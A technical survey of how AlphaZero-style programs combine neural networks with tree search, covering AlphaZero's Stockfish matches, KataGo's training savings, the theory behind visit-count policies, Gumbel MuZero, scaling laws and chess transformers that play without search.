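Part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement came from the design of its network. To measure this, DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Each network used either residual blocks or AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers, and either combined the policy and value or kept them separate. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value added about 600 more. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting game results. It also computes both outputs at once, which leaves time for more simulations. DeepMind thought the more important benefit was that the two tasks shared one set of internal features,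 which discourages features that suit only one of them.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind next applied the method to chess and shogi, and described the resulting program, AlphaZero, in a December 2017 preprint. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final account a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

Chess and shogi can end in draws, so AlphaZero's value estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. It didn't use rotations or reflections of the board, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero also dropped the 55% test, so the latest network always generated the next games. It trained a separate network for each game, with the same design and the same settings except for the root noise and the schedule for reducing the size of training steps. The root noise was adjusted for the typical number of legal moves.

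During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per search, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and newer TPUs to train the networks (64 in the preprint, 16 in the final paper). Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, and 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi.

AlphaZero's rating, measured in games at one second per move, passed Stockfish's after four hours of training. That training used 5,000 TPUs, so a single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The training time for Go is 34 hours in the preprint but 13 days in the final paper.

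In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and lost eight. In the matches reported in the final paper, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, it won 61% of games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's general method can match one that used the board's symmetry to get eight times as much data. They did not test AlphaZero against the stronger 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

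### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The preprint also reported a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't spend longer on critical moves, an ability its developers had put a lot of work into. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran 64 parallel search threads, far more than anyone had tested thoroughly, and had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

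Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book, a database of prepared opening moves. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought the hardware was unequal and said Stockfish was running on roughly the equivalent of his laptop.

DeepMind changed most of these conditions for the final paper.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
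| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead implied by the score | About 100 Elo | About 52 Elo |

The critics were right that the conditions mattered. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's implied lead fell by about half, although a 100-game match gives only a rough estimate. AlphaZero still won, and it also beat both a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It beat the main opponent again when the games began from standard tournament openings.

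It is hard to say whether AlphaZero had a hardware advantage over Stockfish. AlphaZero used the 5,000 TPUs only in training and played on four TPUs and 44 processor cores. Stockfish could not use TPUs, so Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of hardware it was designed for. They also tested AlphaZero with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it still won, so a modest hardware advantage probably did not decide the main match.

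These results apply to the Stockfish of 2016 to early 2018. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could test it against later versions of Stockfish. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same principles, which for a time played at about Stockfish's level. Stockfish has since become the stronger of the two, partly by adopting neural networks of its own. When version 18 was released in 2026, the Stockfish project reported that it had trained these networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero.

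### KataGo and the cost of training

Few groups had the computing resources to train on this scale. Facebook's replication of the method in Go, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. Wu (2019) estimated in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to 5,000 TPUs for three days. DeepMind's final paper says the run lasted 13 days, which would bring the total to about 178 TPU-years.

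David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo to reduce the computation needed for this kind of training. KataGo also starts from random play. Its main run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. The finished program won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 simulations per move. Its training took about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF OpenGo's.

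KataGo saves computation partly by addressing a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Each game gives the value only one result to learn from, so learning the value requires many games. But good targets for the policy require long searches, which increase the computation needed for each game. KataGo runs a long search on a random quarter of turns and a short one on the rest, and trains only on positions from the long searches. For most of the run, long searches used 1,000 simulations and short ones used 200, for an average of 400 per turn. The same computation therefore produced about two and a half times as many games as long searches on every turn would have.

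Besides the winner, KataGo's network learns to predict the final score, who will own each point on the board, and the opponent's next move. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership errors are largest in that corner, whereas the loss alone could have come from a mistake anywhere on the board.

KataGo also handles exploration differently. In AlphaZero, visits that the search makes only because of the root noise become part of the policy target, so the network partly learns to predict bad moves. KataGo gives each move it tries at the root a minimum number of visits. Before training, it subtracts the visits that the ordinary PUCT rule would not have made.

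Wu measured each technique by removing it from a two-day run and estimating how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Training time compared with full KataGo |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Layers that share information across the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and shortcuts for ending games | 1.55 times |
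| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing extra visits and removing them from the targets | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these factors give about a 9-fold reduction in computation, well short of 50-fold. Wu suspects that longer tests would have shown larger effects and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. KataGo also began with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as its final one, and his tests did not measure this reduction separately.

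The techniques in the first and third rows of the table depend on knowledge of Go and together account for a factor of about 2.6. The others could work in other games, but their value may change with the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on limited hardware, notes that the best way to divide computation between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between chess and Go.

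According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's first training run took 513 GPU-days, and the networks available by 2022 had taken more than 15,000. Volunteers now supply the computing power. Their computers, which can be ordinary home machines, play self-play games and send them to a central server, and the project trains new networks on the games.

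## Why does tree search improve on the network that guides it, and when does it not?

AlphaGo Zero's training works only if the search's visit counts give a better policy than the network's own probabilities. They usually do, because the search looks several moves ahead, but they can give a worse one if the search runs too few simulations or relies on inaccurate value estimates.

### Expert iteration

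Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London, working independently of DeepMind, also trained a network to imitate its own search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this method expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which is slow but strong, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to predict the expert's moves. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. They published their first version after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared.

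They tested this on Hex, a game in which one player tries to connect the top and bottom of a board with a chain of stones and the other tries to connect the left and right sides. They ran a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and trained two networks on 100,000 of its decisions, one to predict only the move the search chose and the other to predict the share of visits each move received. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its visits between them, so training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them and gives more weight to positions where the choice matters.

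After 300,000 more examples, this network played about as well without any search as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide that search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, although running the network halved the search's speed. By comparison, an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. Since the network alone was roughly equal to the unguided search, the guided search must have been much stronger than the network too.

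They repeated the cycle and compared it with the self-play method that had refined AlphaGo's policy network. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, and its results varied little between runs. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, with both sides limited to 10,000 simulations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009, but the newest version, which was stronger than 1.0, was not available for the test.

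### What the visit counts approximate

These results show that search can improve on its network. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what kind of policy the visit counts form. Let P(a) be the prior of move a, Q(a) its average value in the search, and y(a) the probability that some new policy gives it. The visit counts approximate the policy y that maximises

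Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y, according to the search's estimates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much y differs from the prior. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference.

To find the best y, consider what a little more probability on move a would add to the total. The derivative is

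Q(a) + λ × P(a) / y(a).

If this were higher for one move than for another, shifting some probability from the second to the first would improve the total. At the best policy it must therefore be the same for every move. Call this shared number α. Setting the derivative equal to α and rearranging gives

y(a) = λ × P(a) / (α − Q(a)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes α at a single value above the highest Q. A move gains probability if it has a high prior or a value close to α.

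The connection with AlphaGo's search is that the PUCT score of a move is this same derivative. Suppose there are k legal moves and N visits so far, of which n(a) went to move a. Count one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero, so that a move's share of visits is (1 + n(a)) / (k + N). If this share takes the place of y(a), and λ is

λ = c × √N / (k + N),

then the derivative becomes Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)), which is the PUCT formula. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where extra probability would raise the total fastest. DeepMind had designed the formula by hand, without this objective in mind.

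Take three moves with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, average values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and a weight of 0.5. The constant α has to satisfy

0.30 / (α − 0.1) + 0.15 / (α − 0.2) + 0.05 / (α − 0.5) = 1,

which gives about 0.72.

| Move | Prior | Average value | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.23 |

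The prior's average value was 0.17, and the new policy's is 0.22. If the values are right, the new policy can never be worse than the prior. Keeping the prior is always an option and carries no penalty, so the best policy must score at least as well even after its own penalty is subtracted.

The weight λ shrinks during the search because √N grows more slowly than N. With c at 2 and three moves, λ is 0.5 after 9 visits and about 0.1 after 400. When λ is 0.1, the policy in the example becomes roughly 0.15, 0.10 and 0.76, and its value rises to 0.41. This schedule makes sense if the errors in the averages are mostly noise, because more simulations then make the averages more reliable.

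Every move with a nonzero prior keeps some probability, because the penalty becomes infinite as y(a) approaches zero. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. A PUCT search that starts with equal priors keeps visiting the worse machine, whose share of the visits falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

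Grill and colleagues show that the older UCT rule also approximates a policy of this kind, but with a different measure of distance from the prior. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) uses the same theory to derive selection rules that account for how much a move's results vary.

### When there are too few simulations

Visit counts only approximate the best policy, and they do so poorly when there are few simulations. With five simulations, each move's share of the visits must be a multiple of one fifth, whatever probabilities the best policy assigns. If an excellent move is first tried in the last simulation, it still has only one visit. A move that the search never tries gets no visits, even if it is the best move available.

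*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which search makes the policy worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling moves from the prior has an expected value of 0.2, because it picks the winning move a fifth of the time. If the search runs two simulations, one on each of the two likeliest moves, both return 0 and the winning move gets no visits. A policy built from these visits has an expected value of 0, and a network trained to match it would learn to avoid the winning move.

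If PUCT counted unvisited moves as worth 0, it would spend its first two simulations in this way. Its third would return to the first move, and its fourth would reach the winning one. The visit counts would then be 2, 1 and 1, giving a policy worth 0.25, which is already better than the prior. AlphaZero's 800 simulations were plenty for chess, which has about 35 moves per position. The danger is greater when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves, and a 19-by-19 Go board has up to 362 moves, counting the pass.

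AlphaZero's random noise at the root sometimes brings a neglected move into the search, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the network's policy is already the best possible, adding noise can only make it worse.

Grill and colleagues proposed computing the best policy y directly from the formula and using it in place of the visit counts. They tested this on a scaled-down MuZero. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but the two were comparable from about 24 simulations upwards. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from giving the network a better target to learn from, which fits the explanation that the visit counts were too coarse. The small gain that remained at 50 simulations came from using the exact policy inside the search, probably because positions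 deep in the tree still have few visits.

### Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero

Danihelka and colleagues found a way to guarantee an improvement even when the search cannot try every move. They start by drawing an independent random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution, which means computing −ln(−ln u) for a number u picked uniformly between 0 and 1. They add it to the log of the move's prior. The move with the highest total,

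g(a) + log P(a),

is then a random draw from the prior. The moves with the n highest totals are n draws without repeats. The search evaluates these n moves and chooses the one with the highest

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a)),

where σ is any function that increases with the value.

The proof compares the first draw, which is the move with the highest total before evaluation, with the final choice, which is the move with the highest total afterwards. If they differ, the final choice started with a lower total and ended with a higher one. σ must therefore have added more to it, which means its value is higher. So the final choice is never worse than the first draw, whatever the random numbers were. Since the first draw is sampled from the prior, the average value of the final choice is at least that of the prior. The argument requires the same random numbers in both steps and assumes that the search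 evaluates the moves correctly.

In the example with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling two different moves includes the winning move about 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough that the sampled move with the highest value is chosen, the expected value is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for playing from the prior and 0 for searching only the two most likely moves.

Values from a real search are noisy, so the search needs to visit the sampled moves more than once. PUCT comes from a rule for maximizing the total reward over all trials, but at the root of a search tree only the final choice of move matters. Danihelka and colleagues therefore use Sequential Halving there. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, the program divides about 50 simulations evenly among all 16, drops the worse half, divides 50 more among the remaining 8, and continues until one move is left.

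They also changed the network's training target to one proportional to P(a) × exp(σ(Q(a))). Moves that the search tried keep their estimated values, and untried moves receive the average value of the current policy. In the example, suppose the search tries only the two worthless moves. Those moves have value 0, and the winning move is assigned the average, 0.2. If σ multiplies values by 5, the winning move's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.40. The increase is justified because if two of the three moves are worse than average, the third must be better. In practice the program has to estimate the average, partly from the value network.

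Ordinary MuZero and Gumbel MuZero were trained on 9-by-9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then tested with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer simulations, but Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. Shorter searches also make training faster. On 9-by-9 Go, going from 200 simulations to 16 allowed about 11 times as many training steps in the same time, provided that the chips training the network could keep up. Each step learns from a shallower search, however, so the program does not necessarily reach a given strength 11 times sooner.

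With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded MuZero on full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero performed about as well as AlphaZero in chess. The method is therefore most useful to people who can't run long searches. *PolarZero* (2025), for example, uses it to reduce the computation needed for self-play in a program that designs components of error-correcting codes.

### Building the search on the optimised policy

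Frankston and Howard use Grill and colleagues' formula to redesign the search. In an ordinary search, each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, so the program has to wait for the network to evaluate one position before choosing the next. A GPU is inefficient when it receives positions one at a time.

The RMCTS algorithm divides the simulations at each position among the moves in proportion to their priors. The shape of the tree therefore doesn't depend on the values found lower down, and the network can evaluate all the positions at the same depth in one batch. The algorithm then works back from the bottom of the tree. At each position it computes the optimised policy y and uses it to average the values of the moves.

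A one-player example shows why it must do this at every level. Moving left ends the game with a score of 1. Moving right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. With equal priors, the average score after moving right is −0.5, so moving left looks better. The optimised policy at the second choice chooses the 2 with 99.6% probability, so moving right is worth about 1.98. With 1,003 simulations, the final policy moves right 98.4% of the time.

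On a single Othello position with 1,024 simulations, RMCTS took 8.9 milliseconds and the ordinary search took 390, about 44 times as long. The difference is smaller in training, where a program can batch positions from many games. With 64 positions in a batch and 512 simulations for each, RMCTS was 5.5 times as fast. The single-position result probably overstates the advantage over a program such as AlphaGo, which ran many simulations in parallel.

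For the same number of simulations, RMCTS is slightly weaker.

| Simulations for RMCTS | Simulations for ordinary search | Average result for RMCTS over 64 Othello games | Time per game, RMCTS | Time per game, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | Lost by 4.0 discs | 0.135 seconds | About 2.3 seconds |
| 512 | 256 | Won by 7.2 discs | 0.178 seconds | About 2.3 seconds |

Networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time. Frankston and Howard tested RMCTS only with small networks on Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, so it is unclear how well it would do in Go or chess.

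The RMCTS paper attributes the loss of strength to the fixed tree. An ordinary search sends more simulations to a move once it starts to look good, whereas RMCTS gives it only the share its prior allows. A move with a prior of 0.0001, like AlphaGo's move 37, would get one simulation in 10,000, and the program would hardly explore the replies to it. The planned fix is to search the same position several times and adjust the shares after each pass.

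### When the value estimates are wrong

More search doesn't guarantee a better policy if the value estimates are wrong. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added search to Atari programs that already played at a superhuman level. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and scored each one by adding its rewards to the program's own value estimate for the final position. It used the real game emulator, so it predicted the outcome of each action correctly, but it still lowered the score in several games, sometimes to the level of random play.

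In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. In one case, the ball was falling to the left and the program's original estimates correctly favoured moving left, but a one-step search chose to move right. The program had almost always moved left in such situations during training, so it accurately estimated the value of moving left, which was low because the program was about to lose. It had rarely seen the positions that followed the other actions, and it overestimated their value.

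A search that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick moves that are overestimated. Suppose the program correctly values one familiar move at 0.1. Four unfamiliar moves are each worth 0, but each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal chance. At least one of the four will look better than the familiar move 15 times out of 16. The one-step search agreed with the original program in only 18% of positions in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite.

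Hallak and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from every line of play that began with an action other than the program's usual choice. They based the penalty on how much larger the value errors were on those lines. With this correction, deeper searches gave better scores, which in several games were more than double those of the original program. The correction works much like the penalty for leaving the prior in AlphaZero's search, since with either one the program needs stronger evidence to depart from what it has learned.

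AlphaZero's use of search throughout training gives it another protection. If the search overrates a move, the program plays it, and the result of the game helps correct the estimate. The Atari programs had no such correction because search was added only after they had finished training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found that learning from games played with search is valuable in itself. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, scoring them from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full program. A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and chose its actions without search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a full search only to choose actions during training raised this to 66.7%, and using it only to compute the targets raised it to 68.5%.

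Self-play can correct only the errors that its games expose. If the network consistently misjudges a type of position that seldom comes up in training, averaging more of its estimates won't remove the error. The weight λ still shrinks as the search continues, so a longer search can follow the mistaken values further from the prior until it reaches positions that the network judges correctly.

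## How much of the strength comes from search, from the network and from computing power?

AlphaGo Zero uses search in matches and in training, where its network learns from the search results. Turning search off in a match therefore removes only part of search's contribution to the program's strength, because the network keeps what it learned in training.

### AlphaGo Zero without search

DeepMind tested the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search in a tournament at five seconds per move. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185. The raw network, which plays the move it gives the highest probability without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten a professional in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament while searching on 176 GPUs. The 89-point difference implies that the raw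 network would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan.

AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,130 points above its own raw network, which would imply that the raw network wins about one game in 211,000. Checking this directly would take millions of games, so ratings this far apart must be based mainly on results against opponents in between. A single rating also can't capture specific weaknesses, so the real win rate could be quite different, for example if the raw network repeatedly misplays a type of fight that search always gets right.

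In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) had a milder form of this problem when they rated programs that play Connect Four. The weakest program they could rate was almost 1,200 points below a perfect player, which implies about one win in a thousand games. Several others never beat the perfect player, so their calculated rating was minus infinity. The 2,130-point gap is good evidence that search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger, but it doesn't measure how often AlphaGo Zero would win.

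A better network did not make search less useful in Go. In the 2016 tests, the full AlphaGo program rated 1,373 points above its policy network alone. The gap was larger for AlphaGo Zero, although the hardware and the search method had also changed by 2017.

### Search in training and search in play

Hamrick and colleagues measured the two uses of search separately in MuZero. Their eight tasks included 9-by-9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three video games (Ms. Pacman, Hero and a simplified Minipacman). In the other three, MuZero controlled a simulated body and had to swing up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run or keep a humanoid standing. It ran 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task.

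When MuZero used full search in only one part of training, it reached about two thirds of its full score. A version that used search both to compute the training targets and to choose actions during training reached 90.3% of the full score without any search in the final test. The trained network therefore retained most of the benefit of search.

Computing targets with search mattered more in Go, Sokoban and Cheetah, while choosing training actions with search mattered more in the other five tasks. Search in the final test made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot. One likely reason is that in most of these tasks the situations in the test are much the same as those in training, so the network can learn the right action in advance. But a game of Go soon reaches a position that did not occur in training.

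Running more simulations in the final test did not help much either. On the seven tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual number. Replacing MuZero's learned model, whose errors may build up over long searches, with an exact simulator raised scores by a median of only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, partly because the simulator revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the player cannot normally see.

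Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search could make up for missing experience. They trained programs to play Minipacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. With an exact simulator, search helped most when the program had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what direct training on the task would achieve. The search still depended on the network's priors and values, which were poor in unfamiliar mazes.

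### Trading search for training

If a network can store the results of search, more training should reduce the search a program needs. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones used boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 because the program MoHex plays them perfectly and could serve as a fixed reference point of 0 Elo. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. These versions played about 700 million games against one another. For each amount of training computation, Jones recorded the highest rating any version reached.

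Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computation would therefore win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He compares this to a much simpler game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other also wins two thirds of the time. That might mean that more computation gives a program a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

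Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven and widened the rating gap between random and perfect play by 500 points. Larger games leave room for larger differences in rating, which is another reason not to compare AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap directly with a gap in chess.

All of these programs searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in their test games. Jones then varied the search in play from 1 position to 512 for the trained 9-by-9 networks. He found that a program with ten times the training computation could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search computation. This trade-off held until the program was searching only a single position. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses his results for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. A smooth curve fitted to part of the data accurately predicts the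 rest, so the benefit of search in play changed gradually as the search grew.

The exchange rate compares ratios, and training takes far more computation than the search for one move. Jones explains that training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up, while a search deals only with the position on the board. Extra training reduces total computation if the program plays enough games. Suppose training takes an amount of computation T, and all the searches the program will ever run in play take S. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces the total if S is more than about 9.6 times T. A program that plays only a few important games should use more search instead.

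### Larger networks and where the trend breaks

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They varied the size of the network and the length of training, and gave every agent 300 simulations per move. To describe the results, they converted each Elo rating r to a playing strength

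γ = 10^(r/400).

If γ is a player's playing strength, player A's expected score against player B is γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). An agent with three times its opponent's playing strength should therefore score 75%.

When training was long enough, playing strength grew as a power of the number of weights in the network, N, with nearly the same exponent in both games:

γ ∝ N^0.88.

With the best network size for each amount of training computation C, it grew as

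γ ∝ C^0.55.

Doubling the size of a fully trained network therefore gives an expected score of about 65% against the original, and doubling the training computation gives about 59%. Ten times the computation adds 220 Elo points, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but the games were different, and Jones varied the number of layers in his networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. Both studies found that strength grows smoothly with computation, but neither gives a rate one could apply to chess or Go.

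Dividing the exponents shows how the ideal network size grows with training computation, C. It grows as C^0.62, so ten times the computation calls for a network about four times as large and a longer training run. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the computation used to train them. The rule is extrapolated very far from small networks on simple games, and Neumann and Gros warn that it may not hold.

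A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same computation per move, those with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the agents with the largest networks fell below that trend. AlphaGo's slower policy network had the same problem in 2016.

The power laws stop holding when agents approach perfect play, because there is little room left to improve. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the laws also broke down in checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, where larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Oware agents trained with other settings were stronger, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play.

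Neumann and Gros trace the problem to the way these games end. Players remove pieces until few are left, and as a result many different games finish in the same small set of positions. The larger Oware networks judged these endings better but opening positions worse. The largest network's accuracy on openings improved early in training and later declined. The loss in the opening mattered more than the gain in the ending, because even an unguided search can usually solve a position near the end of the game, while an opening has far too many continuations for it to solve.

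The explanation is incomplete. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the evidence from checkers is less clear. Chess and Go games don't converge on a small set of endings, so larger networks may not have this problem there.

In Connect Four, the networks and the search complemented each other better. The networks were most accurate on the most common positions, which were mainly early ones. A conventional solver took the longest on these positions and exponentially less time on the rarer, later ones, which the networks judged less accurately.

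### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how strong a chess network could be without tree search during play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. The largest version had 270 million weights. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance.

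The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the chess puzzles in its test set began from a position in the training data, so it had not simply memorised positions. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, while AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had reported that changing the loss function was enough to close this gap.

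The paper's first title was *Grandmaster-level chess without search*, a claim that needs several qualifications. Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do, and that humans often resign lost positions while programs play on. They also note that humans and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. They now limit the claim to games against humans.

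The transformer also had some help from Stockfish during play. When several moves seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. To reduce this problem, Stockfish chose among the transformer's five best moves if they all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this.

Search contributed to the transformer's strength mainly through its training data. Stockfish searched before giving each evaluation, and the transformer learned to predict those evaluations. In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2,299, below the 2,711 of Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move.

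The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. In the table, "value network" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one, without considering the opponent's replies.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
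| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Without search, Leela's value network came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Better training and a better network made up for nearly all of that search. But 400 simulations still added 440 points to Leela's value network and 566 to its policy network. A network can learn much of what search finds, but search can find more when it starts from a better network. The table probably understates the effect of search, since AlphaZero ran twice as many simulations per move in training.

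The strength of Leela's network also comes from earlier searches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network learned from searches guided by an older network.

Network design matters too. For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a transformer for Leela on 500 million games that an earlier network had played with search. Its policy network alone rated 2,347, slightly above the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Much of the reduction comes from running the network once per move instead of once for every legal move. The design also helps by letting the network learn how squares relate on a chessboard. For example, a bishop's most important squares lie along its diagonals and may be far away.

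A small version of the network predicted 59.3% of moves correctly with this method and 57.4% with a simpler way of representing the squares. Doubling the network's size would have added only about 1.5 percentage points. *Chessformer* (2026) develops the idea further and argues that the text-like board description used by Ruoss and colleagues fits the geometry of chess poorly.

Monroe and Chalmers give an example of what such a network can store. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela had built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break through despite having stronger pieces. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the game as almost certainly won. Their network, with no search, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and predicted a draw as the most likely result. They chose the example to show the network's strengths, so it isn't evidence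 of how often this happens.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network, as grandmaster level using its policy network alone. BT4 won all five games in the paper's test against a human, but the opponent was rated only a little above 2,100, well below grandmaster strength. The games therefore aren't enough to confirm the claim.

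### Language models that search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, started with a network that played without search and then added search in two ways. The network has the design of a language model but was trained only on text records of games. It reads a description of the board and lists the legal moves with an estimate of each move's chance of winning. As in the work of Ruoss and colleagues, the training estimates for chess came from Stockfish. The network also learned to write the move Stockfish would choose, so it could finish won games without outside help.

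In external search, a separate program runs an AlphaZero-style tree search and calls the language model to evaluate each position. In chess, the model also generates the legal moves and the resulting positions, so the search doesn't need a program with the rules coded in.

| Search in chess | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
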